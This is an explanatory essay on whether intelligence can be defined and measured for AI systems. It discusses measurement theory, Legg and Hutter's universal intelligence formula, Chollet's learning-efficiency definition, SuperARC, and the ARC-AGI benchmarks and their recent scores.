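# Whether Intelligence Can Be Given One Measurable Definition for AI Systems

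## What the question asks

People most often compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems with one another and with humans by their intelligence, but researchers have not agreed on a definition of it. Some think one definition, tied to a test, could cover every system from a chess program to a person, while others think the word covers many abilities, which differ from one line of work to the next. Psychologists argued about this long before AI systems existed, but the argument now matters in practice because companies announce progress toward machines with human-level intelligence and governments refer to such machines in their policies.

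One line of reasoning runs from the meaning of the word to the management of danger in three steps:

1. Intelligence means different things in different domains, so it has no single definition.
2. Nobody can measure what nobody can define.
3. Nobody can track as a risk what nobody can measure.

A domain is a field of activity with its own tasks and standards of success. If all three steps hold, nobody can monitor for dangerous levels of machine intelligence, because there is no quantity to measure.

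People seldom make the whole argument at once, but they often make parts of it. In the 2024 Scientific American article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists in machines or people, because different problems require different abilities. The article also links testing for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that equals or surpasses humans in intelligence) and managing its arrival to a better understanding of what the term describes. In the same article, the computer scientist Pei Wang says that no regulation could fit all the definitions of AGI. An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, begins its discussion of measuring AI capabilities with Lord Kelvin's remark that you know something about a thing when you can put numbers on it.

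A person can accept one step and reject another. The claim about domains has two halves, joined by the word "so". Someone can grant that intelligence looks different in a laboratory and on a film set and still think that one definition covers both, much as one definition of speed covers swimmers and trains. Someone who doubts that any single definition exists may still think that a useful test can come before a good definition. And someone who considers intelligence unmeasurable can track risk by testing for narrower things, such as whether a system can break into a computer network. Rejecting any step blocks the conclusion, but it does not show that intelligence is one measurable thing.

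In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the AI company Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a response from Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, who wrote that the acceleration of AI progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models grow. A claim like that needs some measure of progress, but it is much less obvious that it needs a measure of intelligence.

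People might call both a research scientist and a film producer intelligent, though their work differs. The scientist picks a question, designs an experiment and works out what the results show, while the producer finds a script, raises the money, hires a director and keeps a large crew on schedule. If an AI system does the scientist's work brilliantly and the producer's work badly, is it more or less intelligent than a system that is middling at both?

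### Definitions, constructs and benchmarks

An operational definition defines a word by the procedure people use to test for or measure what it names. The physicist Percy Bridgman gave the idea its best-known form in 1927, using length as his example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts. People measure a table with a ruler, but scientists measure the distance to the moon by timing a light signal there and back. Bridgman held that two procedures strictly define two concepts, and that using one name for both is justified in practice only if the procedures agree wherever both can be used. Most philosophers have since given up the strict view, but a milder habit survives of stating exactly which procedure a word refers to.

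An operational definition of intelligence might be the profit on her last five films for a producer, and the number of his findings that other laboratories reproduce for a scientist. Both definitions are precise enough to use. But neither person has done the other's job, so nobody can check whether the two measures agree, as Bridgman asked before giving them the same name. AI systems that attempt both jobs could be scored on both measures, which would make that check possible.

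Psychologists usually treat intelligence as a construct, a property that they infer from performance and do not observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which set out the idea at length, describes a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". It gives the example of hunger, which an experimenter can define operationally as the number of hours since an animal last ate. A theorist who thinks of hunger as the body's need for food will not accept this definition as equivalent, because it leaves out how much energy the animal has spent. Profit has the same problem as a measure of the producer's intelligence, because it does not account for luck, among other things. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct that its makers say it measures.

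In AI, the usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) split a benchmark into a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one.

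A test score can misrepresent the ability it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) lists several ways this happens with large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots. A model may have seen the questions during training and memorised the answers. The answer key may contain mistakes. Changing only the names in an arithmetic problem can shift a model's score a good deal, which should not happen if the score reflects arithmetic alone. Kearns argues that users care more about whether a system can do mathematics than about how it does on a particular benchmark, because mathematical ability decides whether it can file their taxes or teach their children.

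Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) concerned notions with many competing definitions or no clear one, such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Researchers therefore do produce numbers without agreed definitions, which is a problem for the claim that measurement needs a definition. A defender of the claim can reply that producing a number is not the same as measuring something, and the missing evidence of validity supports this reply to some extent.

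Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, writes that most benchmarks consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks with answers that are easy to verify, while people in ordinary workplaces may disagree, even afterwards, about whether a task was done well. The benchmark format fits some of the scientist's work but little of the producer's.

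### Ranks, equal steps and true zeros

If someone does put a number on intelligence, what people can say based on it depends on the kind of scale it belongs to. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the standard classification in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). Apart from scales that use numbers only as names, like those on football shirts, it has three kinds.

An ordinal scale only ranks things. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who beat whom, but not whether by a second or a minute. Stevens's own example is the hardness of minerals.

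An interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. But zero degrees Celsius does not mark an absence of temperature, so an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out.

A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero. Length is measured on a ratio scale, so four metres is twice two metres. Calendar dates form an interval scale because the year zero is a convention, while durations form a ratio scale.

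Stevens distinguishes the scales by how far one can renumber their values without losing information. On a ratio scale, one may only multiply every value by a positive constant, *x′ = ax*, as in converting inches to centimetres. An interval scale also allows adding a constant, *x′ = ax + b*, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. An ordinal scale allows any renumbering that preserves the order. Suppose three successive AI systems score 10, 20 and 40 on a test, so that the second improvement looks twice as large as the first. If the scores only rank the systems, squaring them is just as legitimate, and with scores of 100, 400 and 1,600 the second improvement is four times the first. Taking logarithms makes the two improvements equal. Claiming that progress is speeding up therefore requires a scale with equal steps, and claiming that one system is twice as intelligent as another also requires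 a true zero.

Stevens wrote that psychologists assess human intelligence on ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales, and that they do not need to decide what zero intelligence would be.

Some AI measures have a true zero. METR estimates the length of the programming tasks that a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled human would need. Lee reports estimates of about 3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 is very wide (5 to 66 hours). Although 12 hours is four times 3 hours, the newer model is not necessarily four times as intelligent, because the true zero applies to hours of work, and someone would still have to show how intelligence relates to those hours.

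### Seventy definitions and a common core

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), gathers about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and they differ in substance. The psychologist Arthur Jensen calls intelligence "a general factor that runs through all types of performance". Howard Gardner defines an intelligence as an ability to solve problems or create products that some culture values, which allows for several intelligences. Herbert Woodrow defines intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". Edwin Boring's definition is almost purely operational: intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. A film producer would qualify as intelligent under Gardner's definition because of her films, while under Woodrow's the films would matter less than how fast she learned to make them.

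Legg and Hutter nonetheless argue that most of the definitions share three features. Intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combine these features into their own definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They leave out learning and understanding because, they say, an agent would need both to succeed so widely. They concede that no definition is objectively correct and claim only that some are more concise, precise and general than others.

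A later survey partly supports the core. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) drew ten criteria from the same collection and other literature, then asked 303 researchers which ones mattered to their own use of the word. Generalization came first with about 86%, followed by adaptability and reasoning with about 83% each, which fits the emphasis on varied environments. Only 55% chose achieving goals, which Legg and Hutter put at the centre. The wording may explain some of this, since the survey described goal achievement as "accomplishing defined objectives and optimizing for specific tasks", which sounds much narrower than what Legg and Hutter had in mind.

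Agreement on the core definition would not end the dispute. Jensen's general factor and Gardner's several intelligences are claims about how abilities are related, and the core definition is compatible with both. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define general intelligence in almost the same words as Legg and Hutter, but deny that anyone can reduce it to a single quantity without making arbitrary choices.

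Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, describe a spectrum of views, with many researchers somewhere in the middle. At one end, intelligence realism holds that intelligence is a single capacity on which all systems can be compared. At the other, intelligence pluralism holds that it consists of several context-dependent capacities that no single measure captures. Oldenburg et al. also argue that people's view of intelligence affects what they fear: realists tend to worry about one system that surpasses humans in every domain, and pluralists about separate harms in separate domains. If they are right, people's answers about definition and about risk tend to be correlated, even though the two are logically separate steps in the argument.

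Five positions on the question recur in the literature:

- Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and its measure is a weighted total of an agent's success across all environments, which is the formal version that Legg and Hutter (2007) develop in *Universal Intelligence*.
- Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, as the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019.
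- Intelligence is, for practical purposes, a single score that researchers build by combining results from many tests.
- Intelligence is a set of abilities that differ by domain, and no single number can stand for all of them, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold.
- Intelligence needs no precise definition, because the word already picks out a real phenomenon that can do harm whether or not anyone has defined it, a position set out in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, from the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

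## Achieving goals across all environments as the definition

An IQ score ranks a person relative to other people, so it can't be used to compare a person with a chess program. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure that could cover flies, dogs, chatbots and people alike. They expressed mathematically each part of their informal definition of intelligence, which is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The resulting definition is very exact, but nobody can calculate its value for any real system.

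### From goals to a formula

In this framework, an agent is anything that picks actions based on what has happened so far, and an environment is whatever the agent acts on. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how well the agent is doing. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but what earns the reward can differ from one environment to the next. A scientist's environment might reward results that other laboratories reproduce, and a film producer's might reward ticket sales. Dog trainers use rewards in the same way, because they can't explain a goal to a dog in words but can teach it many different things with treats.

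In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. With biased coins, a different guess may be better, and an intelligent player would notice this after some rounds and switch.

The formula measures how well an agent does in a given environment by *V*, the total reward the agent would earn on average. Rewards in any environment can add up to at most 1, so *V* lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the coin game gives a reward of 1/2 for a correct guess in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head has a *V* of 0.5, and an agent that always guesses two heads has a *V* of 0.25.

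Averaging over chance keeps luck from affecting the score. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a man points at $10 notes one at a time and asks the player to answer yes or no. Answering yes wins the note in each of the first 12 rounds, but in the 13th it gets the player shot. An intelligent player would say yes and die, while a less intelligent one who had missed the pattern might say no and live. Likewise, a producer who backs a sensible project that flops has not shown a lack of intelligence.

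The agent must face every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally. Simple environments count more, and the measure of simplicity is *K*, the Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a very short program can print it with a loop. A long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. An environment of complexity *K* gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus *K*, so each extra bit halves the weight. Putting the parts together gives:

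*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)*

The universal intelligence of an agent π, written Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is the sum, over all environments, of the agent's expected reward in each environment μ multiplied by that environment's weight.

The definition gives simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. With this weighting, an agent that prefers simple explanations will do better on average. The weight depends on how complex the environment is, not on how hard it is. An elaborate environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy.

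Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, has very little universal intelligence. Chess is only one environment, its weight is small, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. According to Legg and Hutter, a very basic learning program would outscore it. The program keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, takes that action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. Versions that remember more of the past or plan a step ahead score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed, has the highest possible score. It weights every environment that fits its experience so far by simplicity and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

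It is much less clear where people would fall on this scale. A program that simulated film production would be enormously long, since it would have to include investors, actors and audiences. Even an environment of only 1,000 bits, about as much information as one sentence of text, has a weight of roughly 1 in 10^301. Making films or doing research therefore adds almost nothing directly to a person's score, and the scientist's score would differ from the producer's mostly because of how well they handle simple games and puzzles. Legg and Hutter seem willing to accept this kind of consequence. They point out that much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score about as well as people.

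Legg and Hutter's definition also places no conditions on how an agent succeeds. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent in conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. If such a table let a machine succeed across a wide range of environments, Legg and Hutter would call the machine intelligent. Chollet, who thinks intelligence is about learning efficiently, would disagree, as would people who think success in achieving goals measures power instead.

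### Three environments and two agents

A small example shows how the weights work. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 6 bits.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | *V* of agent A | *V* of agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/16 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 6 | 1/64 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Agent A's score is 0.225 + 0.0125 + 0.003, or about 0.241. Agent B's is 0.125 + 0.056 + 0.014, or about 0.195. A scores higher because its advantage in the simplest environment outweighs B's advantages in the other two, even though B has a much higher plain average (0.77 against 0.43).

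However, a program's length depends on the language it is written in. The formula therefore needs a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program and whose language determines program lengths. A task that takes a long program on one machine may take a single short command on another. Suppose a different reference machine gives the three environments complexities of 6, 4 and 2. The agents behave as before, but B now wins by about 0.289 to 0.077.

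Switching machines can change the ranking of agents, even though it changes complexities by at most a fixed number of bits. This limit exists because any such machine can simulate any other with a translation program of fixed length. Because of this property, called invariance, Kolmogorov complexity is a respectable measure and the choice of machine hardly matters for many purposes. In the example, no complexity changes by more than 4 bits, but 4 bits are enough to multiply or divide a weight by 16.

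### How much depends on the reference machine

Eight years after the definition appeared, Hutter co-wrote a damaging analysis of it. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the reversal in the example has no limit. AIXI gets the top score if the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI, but it can score very poorly if the measure uses a different one.

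The proof uses an environment that gives no reward forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and full reward forever otherwise. On a suitably chosen reference machine, this environment is so simple that it takes up 99.9% of the total weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. By a similar construction, any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence score is "entirely subjective".

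That conclusion may be too strong in practice. The machines in the proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they should count as unnatural. Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged in 2007 that the ranking of agents can change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents and simple machines, and nobody has shown otherwise.

Nobody has a satisfactory account of which machines are natural. One attempt looked for a stable average over all machines, weighted by how easily they imitate one another, but no such average exists. Another idea is to allow only machines that can imitate some trusted machine using a short translation program, but then someone has to choose the trusted machine. So the formula gives a separate definition of intelligence for each reference machine, and people have to choose between them on other grounds, much as they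 would have to decide how much weight to give research relative to film production.

### The no free lunch theorem

Some critics think the whole project is impossible because of the no free lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem concerns search methods, which try out candidates one after another to find a good one. Each possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates counts as a separate problem. Every search method performs equally well after the same number of distinct tries when performance is averaged uniformly over all these problems. A matching result for learning is that no method predicts unseen cases better than any other when averaged uniformly over all possible patterns.

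The eight sequences of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, show why. Suppose a predictor sees the first two digits and guesses the third. A rule that always repeats the second digit is right for four sequences (000, 011, 100 and 111), and a rule that always switches is right for the other four. Every other rule is also right for four, because each pair of opening digits is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another.

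The objection is that if no method beats any other on average, no agent can be more intelligent in general, only better suited to particular problems. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem requires a uniform average, which their formula does not use. In the example, suppose the two simplest sequences, 000 and 111, have weight 1/4 each and the other six have weight 1/12 each. The rule that repeats the last digit is then right with probability 2/3, and the rule that switches with probability 1/3.

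The real world is not a uniform sample of problems either. Almost every problem in a uniform sample is patternless noise, but planets keep to their orbits, and people who liked a film often watch the sequel. A method that exploits such regularities can beat other methods across a very wide range of real problems, and the theorem does not rule this out.

This seems a good enough answer to the claim that general intelligence is mathematically impossible, but it makes the ranking depend on an assumption about which problems are likely or important. All methods tie under uniform weights, while simplicity weights make the order depend on the reference machine. Weighting by the problems that people actually face would produce yet another order. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because AIXI starts out knowing nothing about Earth.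 Google's driving system would drive better, though it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis have argued in public about whether general intelligence exists, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* recounts. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", arguing that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. Hassabis, who co-founded and runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

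LeCun had held this view for some time. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a Paris talk in which he calls AGI a misnomer, again because human intelligence is specialised. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* describes a paper he later co-wrote that proposes a replacement for the term.

Much of this disagreement is about words. LeCun objects to calling human-level intelligence "general", but one can agree with him about humans without giving up on general intelligence. Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, had himself written with Hutter that the human brain is quite specialised. Under their definition, an agent is more general than another if it has a higher weighted total across environments, so people can be specialised and still be far more general than Deep Blue.

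To show that there is no such thing as general intelligence, LeCun would have to show that no reasonable set of weights allows a comparison between agents. Human specialisation is not enough to establish that. But people's ability to learn a great many things does not show that a single scale exists for measuring how general they are.

### From the definition to a finite test

Even with a fixed reference machine, no program can compute *K* for every environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that does the job requires knowing what all the shorter programs do. Some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which ones. There are also infinitely many environments.

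Legg and Hutter call the fact that *K* cannot be computed the main drawback of their definition, but they stand by it because they think a definition is different from a test. They compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although a tester can check for only some regularities. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter likewise define the concept first and leave testers to approximate it, which is the opposite of an operational definition.

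They suggest two ways to approximate the measure. A tester could generate programs at random, let the agent interact with the environment each one describes, and weight the results by program length. Or the tester could work through the programs from shortest to longest, resetting the agent's memory each time so that it cannot learn the order. Both methods need a computable substitute for *K*. One candidate is a measure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin that counts a program's running time as well as its length, so that a short program that runs for a very long time no longer counts as simple. In 2013 Legg and Joel Veness published an approximation of the measure. Leike and Hutter credit them with a way of choosing the weights that gives a purely random agent a score of exactly 1/2.

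A related test, the C-Test by the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo, is older than the formula. In it, people continue sequences of letters, each rated by its complexity using Levin's measure. The sequence a, d, g, j (followed by m) is rated 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x (followed by g), which interleaves two patterns, is rated 12. People who took the test got intuitively reasonable results. In 2007 Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had led to a usable test. Their main complaint was that the test-taker only watches and predicts, and never acts. Elsewhere in the paper, they wrote that success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator".

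Others think the definition should centre on prediction. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions, including one based on maximising reward, using criteria that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed for replacing vague everyday concepts with exact ones. Chen finds definitions based on prediction the most promising but concludes that they do not adequately explain how predictions lead to useful behaviour. He therefore proposes a definition that combines the ability to predict with the ability to benefit from the predictions.

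### SuperARC

The most ambitious recent test in this tradition is SuperARC, which a team led by Hector Zenil of King's College London published in Nature Communications in 2026. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues) builds on the same theory of complexity as Legg and Hutter and cites both AIXI and the C-Test. It treats intelligence as the ability to find a short program that reproduces some data and to use that program to predict what comes next. In an interview with Nautilus (*Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots*, 2026), Zenil describes the history of science as a history of compression. For instance, astronomers collected many observations of the planets and then found a compact model that accounted for them.

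For the main test, the team gave language models 100 short sequences of zeros and ones and asked for a formula that would reproduce each one. A model can answer correctly in three ways:

- It can find a rule that generates the sequence, which is worth up to 1 point.
- It can list the positions of the ones, which is worth up to 0.1.
- It can simply print the sequence back, which is worth up to 0.01.

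The credit for a correct answer depends on how far it compresses the sequence, and wrong answers get no credit. The overall score runs from 0 to 1.

ChatGPT-4.5 scored highest among the language models, at 0.042, and all of its answers were lists of positions. Several models that printed every sequence back scored about 0.008. The newer ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 scored 0 because they got every sequence wrong. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that language models can get worse at basic algorithmic reasoning while their results on human-centred benchmarks improve, and that they remain far from general intelligence.

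The team's own method gets the perfect score of 1. It runs a huge number of very small programs and records how often they produce each short sequence, on the principle that they produce simple sequences more often. For longer sequences, it adds up the results for smaller blocks. The scoring formula uses this same method to measure complexity, so the perfect score follows from the design rather than being a finding.

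The zeros are hard to accept as a plain measure of ability, because printing back a short string of digits is trivial and the Nautilus article begins with an amateur who had recently used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old mathematical problem. Zenil answers that the systems behind such proofs are no longer pure language models, since developers have connected them to symbolic tools. The scoring may also explain the zeros, because a model that attempts a real rule and gets it slightly wrong earns less than a model that copies the digits. Claude 3.5 found real rules for 6% of the sequences, more than any other language model, yet it scored 0.033, the same as Claude 3.7, which found none. The score therefore seems to reflect both a model's ability and the kind of answer it attempts.

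Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues found that the models did much better on sequences of whole numbers than on sequences of zeros and ones. They attribute this to memorised formulas and recommend using only binary sequences. They may be right, but models that were simply better at finding rules in whole numbers would produce a similar result. The team also acknowledges that other encodings could favour other kinds of data, and that a different block size could change which sequences count as complex. These choices play much the same role as the choice of a reference machine, and anyone designing a test meant to be free of human bias still has to make them.

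SuperARC keeps the preference for simple explanations from Legg and Hutter's approach but leaves out the agent pursuing a goal. The SuperARC paper accepts that a system could excel at the test while completely lacking common sense, social intelligence or goal-directed behaviour. A film producer could also score zero and still be very good at her job. Zenil told Nautilus that the team wanted to test the kind of intelligence that is useful in science, not social intelligence.

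## Learning efficiency as the definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) proposes measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can increase skill as much as they like by adding training data or built-in knowledge. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, by contrast, gives an agent credit for success regardless of how it acquired the ability to succeed.

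People find skill at chess convincing evidence of intelligence because a strong human player must have learned the game, using abilities that would have worked for many other subjects. The same inference fails for Deep Blue because its programmers used their own intelligence to build it. AI researchers have long complained that critics stop calling a task a sign of intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. Chollet thinks this complaint confuses the process of acquiring a skill with the skill itself, and that no task demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to learn a broad range of new tasks.

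### Scope, priors, experience and difficulty

Scope, one of the four main terms in Chollet's definition, is the set of tasks that count, each with a value that reflects how much people care about it. Chollet considers the choice of tasks and values subjective and rejects a single absolute scale for all agents. He points out that even human intelligence has a limited scope, since people find their way easily in two dimensions, less easily in three and hardly at all in four. He recommends using the tasks that matter to humans, which he considers the only scope that researchers can meaningfully assess for now.

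Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before training starts, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Chollet measures both against the shortest program that does the task well enough. If what the developers built in accounts for half of that program, the system's priors are 0.5. Irrelevant knowledge counts for almost nothing, and repetition of something the system has already learned doesn't count. But if a slow learner needs to see the same material 100 times to learn it, all 100 count as experience.

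Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution missing from the simplest program that fits the training examples. In one of Chollet's examples, a system learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and that 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. That rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearest one would have labeled it correctly. A film producer who has only made low-budget comedies faces little generalization difficulty with another one, but a lot with a historical epic.

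In simplified form, the formula is:

*Intelligence = average over tasks of [value × difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]*

A system scores higher if it masters valuable tasks that differ a lot from its training, and lower if it needed a lot of knowledge or practice to master them. The full formula also multiplies by the level of skill required and weights each possible course of training by its probability, so a system that reaches the required skill only some of the time gets partial credit.

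Difficulty, priors and experience all depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly, and they vary with the reference machine. In this respect the formula is no more usable than universal intelligence. Chollet wants it to guide research and test design, and does not present it as the one true definition.

### Ten demonstrations or ten thousand

Suppose two AI systems learn to spot faulty readings from a laboratory instrument, and both learn to classify 90% of readings correctly. System A needed 10 demonstrations and system B needed 10,000. Both started with priors of 0.1 and faced a difficulty of 0.5. Each demonstration offers 4% of the information in the solution, so A's experience is 0.4. B learns so little from each demonstration that nearly every one offers as much information as the first, so its experience is about 400.

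A third system, C, also needed only 10 demonstrations, but its developers had built in 90% of the solution. Each demonstration added another 1%. At most a tenth of the solution was left to work out, so the difficulty for C is at most 0.1.

| System | Demonstrations | Skill | Difficulty | Priors + experience | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.1 + 0.4 | 1 |
| B | 10,000 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.1 + 400 | about 0.001 |
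| C | 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 + 0.1 | 0.1 |

The efficiency column sets the task's value to 1 and leaves out the required skill level, which is the same for all three. Using the same difficulty for A and B favors B, since 10,000 demonstrations probably leave fewer unfamiliar situations than 10.

A laboratory manager who only wants this instrument checked can use the skill score, and any of the three systems will do. The efficiency score matters if the laboratory replaces the instrument with a very different one. A would probably need a few more demonstrations and B thousands more, while C might need its developers to come back. Counting demonstrations alone would not have shown the difference between A and C.

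Intelligence may involve more than learning efficiency. Most people would call a scientist with forty years of discoveries intelligent even if he learned new techniques slowly. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. Chollet could agree, since he claims only that his definition is useful.

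### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

The test tries to hold the terms of the formula steady rather than calculate them. To limit priors, it uses puzzles that require only knowledge people seem to be born with: that objects persist and hold together, that some things pursue goals, and the basics of number and geometry. The puzzles use no language or learned symbols, not even arrows. To limit experience, the test gives only a few examples for each puzzle. The result is still a skill score, the percentage of puzzles solved, but a test-taker should only be able to earn it by learning quickly.

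*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-1, gives human scores of 97% and 98% on the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5% in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

The ARC Prize foundation announced ARC-AGI-2, a second version with new puzzles, in March 2025. It keeps 120 of the puzzles fully private for final scoring. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition solved 24.03% of these private puzzles and the 2026 winner solved 91.25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

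One reason for a more thorough redesign was evidence that models had learned the format of the test. Language models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. According to *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of the foundation's analysis, models used the correct colours without being told them, which suggests that ARC puzzles were in their training data.

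ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The games come without stated rules or goals, so players have to experiment, work out what counts as winning and then win. Human testers solved all 135 games without instructions, though not necessarily every game each. The best AI model at launch, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

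This version measures efficiency directly. The score for each level is the number of actions a human needed divided by the number the AI needed, with the result squared. If the human took 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The score also depends on which human is used for comparison. The Decoder describes the standard at launch as the second-best of ten first-time players. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), uses an "upper-median" player, which is an easier standard, and lets an AI that beats it earn up to 115% on a level.

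Scores rose very quickly:

| Model | Date reported | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% ($26,098) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
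| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Setting the model to reason harder made the test cheaper to run, because it then needed fewer actions. At medium effort in the standard setup, Astra scored only 38.6%, and running the whole test cost $48,090.

Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-2 is effectively solved and that the foundation now plans ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. ARC-AGI-4 will test whether systems can come up with new ideas, not just apply known ones.

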